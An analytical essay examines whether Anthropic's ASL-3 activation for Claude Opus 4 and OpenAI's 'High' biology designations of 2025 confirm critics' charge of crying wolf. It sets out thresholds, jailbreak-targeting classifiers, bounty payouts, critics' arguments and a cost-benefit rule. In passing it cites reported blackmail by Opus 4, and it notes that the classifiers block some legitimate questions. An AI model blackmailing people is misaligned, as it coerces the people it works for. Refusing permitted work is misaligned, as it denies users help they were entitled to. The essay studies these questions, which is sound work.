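# Do precautionary AI safeguards without observed harm confirm the charge of crying wolf?

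## What Anthropic and OpenAI activated in 2025, and on what grounds

Anthropic and OpenAI, which make Claude and ChatGPT, each publish a voluntary policy on the most dangerous things an AI model might be able to do. Each company defines levels of dangerous ability in advance and commits to testing new models for them and applying stronger safeguards to any model that reaches one. Both policies cover biological weapons, particularly the possibility that a model could help someone with ordinary scientific training make one.

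Anthropic and OpenAI first activated their stronger safeguards in 2025. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) Standard, a set of security and misuse protections aimed at sophisticated non-state attackers. On 17 July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run code on a user's behalf, and treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. It did the same for GPT-5 on 7 August. Anthropic said it could not rule out that its model was dangerous, and OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence of danger but had chosen to be careful. Such decisions are precautionary designations, in which a developer treats a model as if it had crossed a capability threshold because it cannot show that the model has not.

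The charge of crying wolf is that AI developers repeatedly warn of dangers that do not appear, and so lose credibility. Some critics add that the warnings are unfalsifiable, meaning that no observation could count against them. Whether safeguards without observed harm confirm the charge of crying wolf depends first on what Anthropic and OpenAI claimed, and on the rules under which they made those claims.

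### The two thresholds

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version that took effect eight days before the Opus 4 launch, a capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed beforehand, that signals two things when a model reaches it: risk has risen meaningfully under the existing safeguards, and the safeguards need upgrading. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has since replaced that version.)

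The threshold behind the Opus 4 decision is called CBRN-3, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist" individuals or groups "with basic STEM backgrounds" in "obtaining, producing, or deploying" such weapons. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background. The company specified that assistance is measured by comparing what potential attackers could achieve with full access to the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The attackers have funding and up to a year, and start without specialised expertise. The difference between the two results is what the field calls uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with a model than with a baseline such as internet search.

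Anthropic admitted in footnotes that this comparison is hard to make in practice and that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold. It works from a confidential list of specific capabilities of concern. The public wording is also slightly inconsistent. The policy's summary table refers to helping people create or obtain and deploy weapons, but the detailed appendix has "or deploy" instead of "and deploy". A model that could help a student acquire a pathogen, but not spread it, would meet the appendix definition but arguably not the one in the table.

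OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), updated on 15 April, has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model has High capability if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) that enables them to create "known biological or chemical threats". Assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what novices could get with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the baseline OpenAI chose. Critical capability is a much higher threshold, which includes, for example, enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new kind of threat. The framework covers severe harm, which OpenAI defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

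The two definitions are similar, and both compare a model with a past baseline, which is 2021 for OpenAI (before ChatGPT) and 2023 for Anthropic. Help that every current model offers can therefore still count towards the threshold, despite the common objection that a would-be attacker could get the same help from a rival chatbot. So a finding that a model had crossed CBRN-3 or High would not, on its own, mean that its release had added much to the existing risk.

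Neither definition includes a number. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a critic objected that the High threshold doesn't specify whether a model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic likewise doesn't quantify "significantly". Two careful assessors could therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about whether a model had crossed a threshold.

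### Who has to show what

Anthropic put the burden of proof on the claim that a model is safe enough for ordinary safeguards. To keep a notably more capable model under ASL-2, its baseline standard, the company has to show that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements that outsiders could make after release. Anthropic listed four parts to this showing:

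- a convincing map of the ways in which attackers might use the model;
- tests that give strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills;
- a demonstration that researchers with realistic resources cannot draw the skills out, using a version of the model without its safety training;
- a forecast, which may be informal, of how far results will improve before the next round of testing.

If Anthropic cannot show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, it commits to act "as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Stronger protection therefore applies both when a model has reached the threshold and when Anthropic has not established that it is sufficiently far below. A footnote to the clause describes almost exactly what happened with Opus 4. Anthropic expected that there might be "a substantial period" in which models were not demonstrably close to a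 threshold but the company could not rule out the risk to its own satisfaction.

According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic began requiring an affirmative case for safety in October 2024, on the grounds that tests chosen in advance might miss emerging risks or prove too conservative. This was seven months before Opus 4, so the company did not invent "we cannot rule it out" for that launch. But the rule also makes designations without a positive finding quite likely as models improve, because the case for safety gets harder to make each time. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the case succeeds, and no regulator checks their decision.

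A rule-out evaluation is a test that a model must fail for the developer to conclude that it lacks a dangerous capability. The term appears in Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*; a system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. A written exam on laboratory troubleshooting could serve as a rule-out evaluation. A model that fails the exam is unlikely to guide a novice through the real work, but a pass is only weak evidence that it could. A rule-in evaluation is a harder test, which a model must pass for the developer to conclude that it has the capability. An example would be a trial in which novices using the model complete real laboratory steps that a comparison group cannot. Anthropic's clause applies the stronger safeguards to any model that passes every rule-out test, even if no one has shown that it can pass a rule-in test.

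The body of OpenAI's framework contains no matching clause. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, reviews the test results. It can find that a model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for deeper research, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. If automated test results stay below preset "indicative thresholds", the group may conclude that the model lacks High capability. Otherwise, OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

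Some of OpenAI's provisions lean towards caution. OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It starts work on safeguards once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. It also accepts that new kinds of risk may call for significant safeguards against harms "that have never been realized". These provisions permit a precautionary designation but don't require one, so OpenAI's decisions in July and August 2025 were discretionary, whereas Anthropic's followed at least partly from a rule.

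### From Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5

In February 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 under ASL-2 because it judged the model sufficiently far below the CBRN-3 threshold. But the model had improved somewhat on proxy tasks for biological weapons work, and the company expected later models to be near the threshold soon. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published with Opus 4, Anthropic decided after the Sonnet 3.7 launch to apply the stronger protections to its next most advanced model pre-emptively, "even if we had not yet determined that they were necessary". It wanted to have the protections ready before it might need them, and to start debugging them early.

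So Anthropic had chosen to protect its next flagship model before it had the final results. Those results gave it a second reason, because Opus 4 did clearly better than Sonnet 3.7 on key evaluations and Anthropic concluded that it "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3. In its launch announcement, Anthropic presented the step partly as a duty and partly as a choice. It restated the rule about models not yet shown to be far enough below a threshold, and said that the policy "allows us to err on the side of caution". In practice this distinction made no difference, since on launch day the company was still evaluating Opus 4 and had not shown that the model was far enough below the threshold to qualify for ASL-2.

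Anthropic called the activation "precautionary and provisional" and said it might remove or adjust the protections if it concluded that Opus 4 had not passed the threshold. On the same day, it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2 because it judged that the model's more modest gains did not approach the level of concern.

In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, TIME magazine's report of the launch, Perrigo quoted Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan: "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky". Kaplan said Opus 4 was "close enough that we can't rule it out". But he also told Perrigo that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID with the model's help, and that Anthropic's modelling suggested this "might be possible". A reader who remembered only the remark about COVID would have taken away a much stronger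 warning than the official report gave.

OpenAI activated its safeguards eight weeks later. It wrote in the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm, and that it had "chosen to take a precautionary approach". Earlier models had been "on the cusp" of High capability, and OpenAI believed that recent improvements, even if each looked minor alone, could together carry a model over the threshold.

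The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeats the July wording almost exactly, this time for gpt-5-thinking, the deeper reasoning model within GPT-5. Later in the document, however, OpenAI wrote that the model "remains on the cusp" of High capability, and that it was applying the designation "primarily to ensure organizational readiness for future updates". The July and August statements concern different systems, so they need not conflict, but OpenAI used the same label in July because a model might already have crossed the threshold and in August mainly because a later version might.

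The two companies also justified their safeguards differently. Anthropic's "We cannot rule it out" means that it tried to establish safety and failed, whereas OpenAI's "We do not have definitive evidence" means only that nobody has established danger, which would also be true of a plainly harmless model. OpenAI's statement is informative because of the accompanying judgement that its models were on the cusp. Both companies also wanted to practise with safeguards before they were certain to need them, a motive that has little to do with warning anyone. To the extent that the 2025 designations were rehearsals, they are poor examples of a false alarm, though someone who read only the introduction to the GPT-5 card could not have known that its designation was mostly a rehearsal.

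### What the safeguards consist of

Neither company withheld its model. Anthropic's main addition for Opus 4 was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' prompts and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of harmful content. Anthropic trained them on artificial examples of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable requests. CBRN-3 covers four types of weapon, but the company at first aimed the classifiers only at biological weapons.

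Their main target is the universal jailbreak, a prompting technique that reliably gets past a system's protections. Experts had told Anthropic that a model would contribute to such weapons mostly by helping, over many exchanges, with long and failure-prone processes. The company therefore focused on blocking sustained help rather than single facts that are already easy to find. Besides the classifiers, it runs slower monitoring of past traffic and pays outside researchers who report jailbreaks. Perrigo reported that by launch one researcher had earned $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic then patched. Vetted organisations with legitimate needs can get exemptions from some of the blocking.

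The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. A thief who copied them could run Opus 4 without the classifiers. Anthropic described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are a very large file, a low enough limit would slow a theft and give the company time to notice it. The standard does not cover state hacking programmes that specifically target Anthropic.

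OpenAI built something similar for ChatGPT agent. It trained the model to refuse all requests for help with weapons and to withhold detailed, actionable instructions on research that could serve either medicine or an attack. It also added two layers of automated checks that cover all of the agent's traffic. A fast classifier flags anything related to biology, and a reasoning model then allows or blocks the answer. OpenAI tuned this system to catch as much dangerous content as possible and accepted that it would sometimes block harmless requests. The company also bans users who try to create a biological threat and may, in extreme cases, notify the police. It was preparing a less restricted version for vetted customers in biodefence and the life sciences. This version would answer detailed questions on dual-use research but still refuse to help with weapons.

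## The critics' case that these designations are false alarms

New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, while moderating a panel at the newspaper's DealBook Summit, said AI safety advocates have a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world". He was describing how people had started to discount the advocates' predictions. Other critics go further, and they often combine several complaints in a single post or interview.

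Those complaints amount to four charges: that the danger isn't there, that developers word their claims so that nothing could refute them, that the companies profit from warning people, and that they withhold the evidence, so outsiders must take it on trust. A critic can hold any one of these views without the others, and each needs different evidence. Most of the critics were responding to warnings about human extinction or cyberattacks, or to later Anthropic models, rather than to the 2025 designations, and some of their arguments apply to ASL-3 and High capability better than others.

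### The danger is not there

Martin Casado, an investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a general version of this charge in *Base AI Policy on Evidence, Not Existential Angst* (2024), five months before the Opus 4 launch. He argued that governments should depart from existing rules only once they understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the new kinds of risk it adds to those of older computer systems. He thought the discussion of such risks still consisted of "research questions and hypotheticals". He wrote that many people had called GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, too dangerous to release, but that companies had since run far more powerful models for years with "minimal effects on the threat landscape".

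GPT-2 is a good example for the critics because the warning concerned a particular model and there has been plenty of time to check it. It shows that people close to the technology can overestimate a model's dangers. But it provides little evidence about whether Opus 4 could help someone make a pathogen, since GPT-2 was a far weaker system and the main worries about it did not involve laboratory work.

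Casado's marginal risk is close to what the developers call uplift. But Casado would leave the existing rules alone until someone has established that risk, whereas Anthropic puts the burden of proof on the claim of safety. Casado was writing about laws, though, and his argument doesn't obviously rule out a company being more careful with its own product.

In June 2026 an anonymous biologist placed the burden of proof where Casado had, in a guest post on Cremieux's blog titled *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*. The post followed the release of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model that went offline after the US government ordered foreign nationals' access to it suspended. The biologist accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" and saw "no coherent, empirically founded argument" that current frontier models enable mass murder more than other technologies do. The biologist argued that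 companies generally build products to satisfy customers, so we should strongly presume that a new product is not dangerous enough to need regulation in advance.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared AI to cars, aircraft and drugs, which governments regulate. The biologist replied that this comparison reflects survivorship bias, because people remember the regulations that lasted and forget those that governments abandoned. For example, the US government once listed cryptography as a munition and severely controlled it.

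The biologist also objected on scientific grounds to Amodei's suggestion that AI could replace many slow and expensive steps in clinical trials. According to the biologist, nobody can reason their way to a drug, so even unlimited intelligence would leave researchers with the slow work of sampling from real biology. The same bottleneck ought to slow down someone designing a weapon. But this objection is about discovery, so it applies best to new weapons. OpenAI's High threshold concerns known threats, which others have already discovered and a novice has to reproduce.

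A lack of practical skill and equipment might stop a novice. Anson Ho and Arden Berg, of the research organisation Epoch AI, examined this objection in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025), three weeks after the Opus 4 launch. They explained that sceptics emphasise somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill that people acquire by doing experiments and cannot easily put into words. Multiple-choice exams don't test it, and neither do most trials in which volunteers write plans with a chatbot's help. Sceptics also point out that well-equipped virology laboratories are expensive and hard to acquire unnoticed.

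Ho and Berg thought sceptics might be overstating both obstacles, because expert virologists do not seem to treat physical skill as much more important than the other barriers, and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the existing tests did not provide strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to develop bioweapons. But they still judged Anthropic "largely justified" in activating ASL-3, because the same tests left the danger plausible. A reader can therefore accept much of the sceptics' case about the evidence without calling the activation a false alarm.

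Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Casado's firm, is a prominent accelerationist (someone who wants AI developed as fast as possible). *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023), which appeared before either company had published its capability thresholds, dismissed four commonly cited AI risks but accepted a fifth, that AI will "make it easier for bad people to do bad things". On biological weapons, he wrote, "Create a bioweapon? That's a crime." He wanted governments to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence, including biological defence. He objected to restricting the technology itself, a position compatible with models giving real help to attackers. He did not discuss how a developer should treat a model that might give such help.

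### Nothing could count against the claim

Andreessen also made the best-known complaint about falsifiability, aimed at people who believe that AI may kill everyone. He asked, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and wrote that the question went mainly unanswered apart from "You can't prove it won't happen!" A later essay, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, makes a related complaint about the theory that AI systems develop "alien drives". Supporters cite many incidents, including blackmail by Opus 4 and antisemitic output from the chatbot Grok, but the essay argues that none of them supports the theory.

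No prominent critic seems to have called the ASL-3 or High designation unfalsifiable. The closest complaint, made on LessWrong, is that OpenAI's High threshold is vague because it has no number attached. The charge against the 2025 designations is therefore a reconstruction from a wider complaint about AI warnings.

A critic could build the case from Anthropic's decision to protect its next flagship model before it had the final test results. Strong results gave the company a reason to keep the protections, but it could have kept them after weaker results too, because someone might later find a better way to draw out the model's abilities. If a year passes without an attack, Anthropic can credit its safeguards or say that no capable attacker has tried yet. If an attack happens, it can say it was right. The critic can add that Anthropic assesses its own decisions, partly against a confidential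 list. On this account, an outsider in May 2025 could not have named a result that would have obliged the company to admit a mistake.

This complaint is in one respect more troubling than the one about extinction, which at least concerns a forecast of an event. A developer that says "we cannot rule it out" is describing its own uncertainty, which outsiders are poorly placed to check. Anthropic has a partial answer in Claude Sonnet 4, which it cleared for ordinary safeguards.

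### The companies profit from the warning

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's adviser on AI, made the most influential version of this charge. In October 2025 he wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups. He later repeated the accusation on the podcast he co-hosts, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

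Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern deep learning and for years Meta's chief AI scientist, said much the same two years before Sacks. Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023) quotes him accusing Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis of "massive corporate lobbying". He feared that "a small number of companies will control AI". LeCun worries particularly about open models, whose weights anyone can download. Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation after Anthropic published a report on a cyberattack that it said AI had carried out with almost no human oversight. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* reports that LeCun responded by accusing companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to push for rules that would disadvantage open models.

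Anthropic and OpenAI imposed the 2025 safeguards on their own products, at no cost to start-ups. The capture theory would therefore apply to the designations only if lawmakers later cited them to justify rules that small firms can't afford. Murphy's reaction to the cyberattack report suggests that could happen, but it would be an indirect way to hurt competitors, and in the meantime the two companies bear the cost of the safeguards.

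Another theory is that the warnings are marketing, which needs no new laws. A model that might help build a weapon sounds like a powerful model, and a company that guards it carefully sounds like a responsible one. In Ingram, in *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, the journalist Mathew Ingram summed up the suspicion by imagining a boy who cries wolf while also trying to sell "shares in Wolf Inc." (He added that most people who use the fable forget that the wolf eventually came.)

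The suspicion grew in 2026, when both companies were preparing to go public. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data company PitchBook, thought they were building a "moat" against smaller competitors and "using the safety as the reason", according to *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*, an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. In June the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said that their talk of a possible slowdown "comes off to me as pre-IPO marketing", Daily Sabah reported. Rolfes and Marcus were discussing calls for caution made a year after the designations, so their remarks are at best indirect evidence of why Anthropic activated ASL-3.

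Andreessen suggested a motive other than money. He recalled John von Neumann's remark about J. Robert Oppenheimer's regret over helping to build the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." On this theory, developers who warn about their own inventions are boasting about how important those inventions are.

Ho and Berg noted that AI companies also have the opposite incentive, to under-test for biological risk or under-report it, because a worrying result brings extra work and delay. When they reviewed eight companies in June 2025, they found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had run such tests. If biological warnings were a dependable way to sell AI, we might expect more companies to issue them. A defender of the marketing theory could reply that the warnings help only companies that already sell themselves as careful, which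 fits Anthropic better than OpenAI.

The critics have interests too. Andreessen and Sacks are technology investors, LeCun worked for a company that gave away its models' weights, and the AI start-up Mechanize sponsored the anonymous biologist's post. If a financial interest were enough to discredit a claim about AI risk, most people in the debate would be discredited. Andreessen wrote that it isn't sufficient to "impugn their motives" and that both sides' arguments should be considered on their merits.

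### Outsiders must take the evidence on trust

Anthropic and OpenAI published long reports on their tests, but even long reports can leave out what readers need to check them. Ho and Berg gave an example from Anthropic's account of Opus 4. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a bioweapon, some with the model's help. Anthropic said that a fivefold improvement over an internet-only baseline would indicate significant additional risk, and gave the baseline score as 25%. Five times 25% is 125%, which is impossible if scores stop at 100%. Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores or published the marking scheme.

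A company has good reasons to withhold some details, because a full marking scheme for a bioweapons plan could help someone write one. But Ho and Berg doubted that this explained everything missing. Disclosing the range of possible scores would not help an attacker, and disclosing how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's abilities probably wouldn't either. They concluded that outsiders could "do little more than take what the labs say on trust", even with the companies that disclosed the most. They considered Anthropic the most forthcoming of the eight, with ten biological evaluations reported for Opus 4 against four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

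The anonymous biologist complained in 2026 that Anthropic still combined "strong public claims about biological risk" with "poor public evidence of biological competence". By September of that year, outsiders could at least form a view. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* is an independent assessment of whether a later Anthropic model had crossed CB-2, the company's newer threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. On the public evidence, the reviewers agreed with Anthropic that it probably had not, but they found that the conclusion depended too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts. Readers cannot repeat those judgements, even when they can follow Anthropic's reasoning.

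Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the same charge about other Anthropic claims. When the company withheld a model, saying it was too good at finding security flaws, she pointed out that it had offered no comparison with existing automated tools and no false-positive rates. She said that withholding the model served Anthropic's "safety first" image but "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, has also dismissed Anthropic's classifier for nuclear weapons as security theatre, in comments that the AI Now Institute republished. She argued that the classifier has nothing to protect if the model never saw nuclear secrets during training.

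Neither criticism fully fits the 2025 biological designations. Anthropic released Opus 4, so outside experts could examine it, but they couldn't examine the version without safety training, which the company's rule partly depends on. The point about secrets is weaker for biology, where scientists publish a lot of relevant work. But Khlaaf's demand for a baseline comparison and an error rate applies to any safeguard, including ASL-3.

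### Critics who want less regulation and critics who want more

Sacks and Khlaaf both accuse Anthropic of putting on a show, but they want opposite things. Sacks thinks exaggerated warnings lead to harmful regulation, and his remedy is to ignore the warnings. Khlaaf objects that nobody outside the company can check them, and the obvious remedy for that is independent access to the models and the data.

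Many of the critics on Khlaaf's side also think that warnings about catastrophe draw attention away from harms that AI is already causing. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, told reporters that "the real danger is not in the future". Daily Sabah listed her concerns as job losses, expanded surveillance and growing concentrations of power. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that the industry was again discussing existential risk while neglecting current safety problems, such as military systems that already kill people. This argument isn't confined to people who favour regulation. LeCun made a version of it in 2023 when he mentioned the exploitation of workers.

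The argument about present harms does not show that a precaution against bioweapons is a mistake, because a company could run its biological classifiers and also refuse military contracts. The argument is stronger as a claim about limited public attention and who chooses where it goes. In the Los Angeles Times report, Conrad Stosz, the former head of the US government's AI testing centre, said the companies were promising to set the terms of their own audits and choose the auditors, rather than asking for more oversight from that agency. Stosz now works for an organisation that tests AI models, so he has an interest in how those audits turn out, but his point applies to ASL-3 and High capability, where each developer judged its own model.

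Some of these critics believe that the danger is real and that companies are doing too little about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press that he still feared AI could greatly increase the creation of bioweapons. He complained that the companies' public warnings were a way to "dissipate and redirect" the political will to act. He might see a designation that leaves the model on sale as too weak a response to a real danger.

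### If the developers mean what they say

There is some evidence that AI leaders believe their own warnings. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis and the AI chiefs of Microsoft and Meta signed an open letter in June 2026 warning of AI-derived bioweapons. A public letter could be marketing, but Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the people building these systems as voicing the same fear more bluntly in private. That account relies on its journalists' access to those people, so readers can't verify it independently. Some critics also accept that the fear is sincere. Andreessen wrote of the true believers, "strap them to a polygraph, they really mean it". LeCun, who had earlier accused Anthropic of scheming, blamed the alarm over its Mythos model on "self-delusion", according to Telecom Live's *Meta's most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*. That explanation implies that the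 people raising the alarm believed it.

If Anthropic and OpenAI believe their own warnings, the accusation that they invented the danger fails, but the rest of the profit charge remains. Andreessen divides the supporters of any reform into "Baptists", who believe in it, and "Bootleggers", who make money from it. The names come from the two groups that favoured the American ban on alcohol. In his account, the Bootleggers usually win, "even when the Baptists are right". A sincere warning from Anthropic could therefore still lead to rules that protect large companies from small ones.

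The critics' other charges don't depend on bad faith. An honest developer can be wrong about what a model enables, follow a rule that no result would overturn, or publish too little for anyone else to check. The charge of publishing too little would hold even if the danger were real. Proof of insincerity would also do little to settle whether a model is dangerous, because a company could exaggerate for profit and still have built a model that helps novices make weapons.

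## The developers' case that a precaution is not a prediction

Anthropic and OpenAI defend the 2025 designations as decisions under uncertainty. A family that buys fire insurance isn't predicting a fire, and a year without one doesn't make the purchase a mistake. On this view, we should judge a designation by what the developer knew at the time and the burden the safeguards imposed, even if no harm followed.

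### How the developers explained themselves

If Anthropic was unsure whether it could rule out "uplifting a novice terrorist", Jared Kaplan told Perrigo, "then we want to bias towards caution". He gave the example of Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Kaplan thought that most other methods might let a terrorist kill 10 or 100 people, whereas COVID had killed millions. His argument combined a very large possible loss with a chance that Anthropic couldn't exclude, and he didn't put a number on that chance.

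OpenAI's staff reasoned similarly about ChatGPT agent. Boaz Barak, a member of the company's technical staff, said OpenAI couldn't be sure that the model would enable a novice to cause severe biological harm, but that releasing it without thorough protections would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*). Keren Gu, a safety researcher there, likewise said that OpenAI had activated the safeguards without definitive evidence.

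Barak also made a stronger claim, writing that "the risk is very real" and that models had stopped being mere substitutes for a search engine some time after 2024. He reasoned that materials are less of an obstacle for biological weapons than for nuclear ones, so security depends more on how few people have the knowledge and laboratory skills. He thought ChatGPT agent without safeguards could narrow the gap in knowledge. These are factual claims that could be wrong, so the defence that a precaution is not a prediction applies to OpenAI's designation but not to everything its staff said in support of it.

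The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, published *ChatGPT Agent Setting Industry Leading Example for Biosecurity Safeguards* by Nikki Teran, one of its technical consultants. Teran praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High "even without definitive evidence of risk" and called this kind of precaution essential for emerging technologies. Teran relied on OpenAI's own account of its tests, so the post shows that a biosecurity specialist approved of the policy but adds no evidence about the model. It also left open how well the safeguards would resist jailbreaks and how quickly OpenAI would notice an attacker.

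Dario Amodei separated precaution from prediction most clearly in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He wrote that he did not expect biological attacks as soon as they became widely possible and "would bet against that". But he thought the risk, added up over millions of people and a few years, was serious enough to require strong measures. A first year without attacks would therefore not hurt his credibility, because he had said he did not expect them that soon.

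### When a precaution is worth its cost

A simple rule from decision theory makes the argument more exact. A developer should activate safeguards if

p × r × L > C

where p is the chance of a disaster without the safeguards, r is the share of that risk which the safeguards remove, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the safeguards. The left-hand side is the loss that the safeguards prevent on average. All four quantities have to cover the same period, such as a year.

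Neither company has published figures for this rule, so these are invented. Suppose the safeguards remove half the risk (r = 0.5), a disaster would cost $1 trillion (L), and the safeguards cost $100 million (C). The break-even value of p is C / (r × L) = $100 million / $500 billion = 0.02%, so activation is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above 1 in 5,000.

Now suppose the chance is actually 1%, which is 50 times the break-even value. The safeguards then prevent an average loss of $5 billion for $100 million, so activating them is clearly right. But if developers faced this situation 100 times, about 99 of their activations would be followed by no disaster even if the safeguards did nothing at all. Someone who judged each decision by its outcome would count nearly all of them as false alarms. (An uneventful outcome doesn't vindicate the developers either, since it is also what we'd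 see if p were zero.)

The calculation is only as accurate as the estimate of p, and the developers' evidence doesn't provide one directly. Amodei wrote that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. To estimate p from this, we'd also need to know how often people try and how often they would succeed without help.

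Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that someone makes a serious attempt, and that a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. Then p is 0.15%, well above the break-even value. If the chance of an attempt is only 0.5%, p falls to 0.015%, below the break-even value, even though the model still triples the attacker's chance of success.

Amodei thought the best objection to his view was that people capable of using a model for an attack might never want to. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and might take months of patience that most disturbed individuals don't have. He answered that a lack of motive would be "very flimsy protection", because motives change and a rare motive "only has to materialize once". That is a good reason not to set p at zero, but we can't infer from it whether p is above 0.02%.

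*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which isn't about AI, converts experts' long-range forecasts into yearly risks of a genetically engineered pandemic that kills more than 1% of humanity. The implied risk nearly doubles between the 2020s and the period from 2030 to 2050, rising by 0.17 percentage points, so it starts at roughly 0.2% a year. That is about ten times the break-even value in the example, but it covers every possible cause, and any one chatbot might account for very little of it. But 1% of humanity is about 80 million people, so a loss of $1 trillion would value each death at only $12,500. A more realistic L would make the break-even value much lower.

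People who disagree about p can therefore follow the same rule and reach opposite conclusions. Anthropic (2026) ran into this problem when it tried to persuade others. When it announced the third version of its policy, it admitted that its uncertainty about whether models had passed the thresholds left it with "a weak external case" for action across the industry. The rule can justify a company's spending on its own safeguards, but it gives a sceptical competitor or government little reason to do the same.

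### Whether a large enough loss justifies anything

A critic can object that the rule lets a developer justify any precaution by imagining a bad enough disaster, because L multiplies everything else on its side. If L in the example were a thousand times larger, the break-even chance would be 1 in 5 million. Nobody could show that the risk from a new model was below that, and probably nobody could show it for a new search engine or biology textbook either.

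Part of Amodei's essay is open to this objection. He discussed "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of ordinary biological molecules, which existing life might be unable to digest. He conceded that such risks were obscure and might seem unlikely, but argued that the consequences were large enough to take them seriously. However, he said that only models far more capable than today's could help someone create mirror life, and he defended the ASL-3 safeguards with Anthropic's measurements of existing models.

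C can also include speculative losses. As Nolan noted, the abilities that could help an attacker could also lead to life-saving medicines. If a safeguard has a tiny chance of delaying a cure for a disease that kills millions, C includes that very large loss multiplied by its very small chance. Someone who counts every imaginable disaster the safeguard might prevent, but includes only the computing bill in C, will always favour the precaution.

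Defenders can answer by limiting the rule to precautions that start only after some evidence of danger, impose little burden, and can be reversed. The 2025 activations met the burden condition best and the other two less fully.

Both companies still released their models, and Kaplan told Perrigo that Anthropic wasn't trying to block every misuse and wanted to "really narrowly target the most pernicious". Anthropic left aside some weapons that could kill people but would not, in its view, cause a pandemic. Claude was bringing in more than $2 billion a year at the time, so Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to keep the safeguards narrow. Amodei later put the cost of the classifiers at close to 5% of the cost of running some models, and Anthropic said it implemented ASL-3 "at reasonable costs to the operation of the company". That statement doesn't cover the effect on users, some of whom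 were bound to have legitimate questions blocked.

The developers have a good answer to the objection as long as their precautions impose only a small burden. If Anthropic was wrong about Opus 4, it wasted some computing power and inconvenienced some biologists. The same argument would not justify withholding a model for years or banning a whole type of research, because those precautions could do great harm if the danger did not exist. Anthropic itself doubted that the burden would remain reasonable at higher safety levels.

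Anthropic had more evidence for putting Opus 4 under ASL-3 than Sonnet 4. Opus 4 had stronger test results, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried before. If Anthropic had considered only the size of the possible disaster, it would have put Sonnet 4 under ASL-3 too. But it decided to activate ASL-3 for Opus 4 before the final results came in, so the evidence supported the decision but did not originally prompt it.

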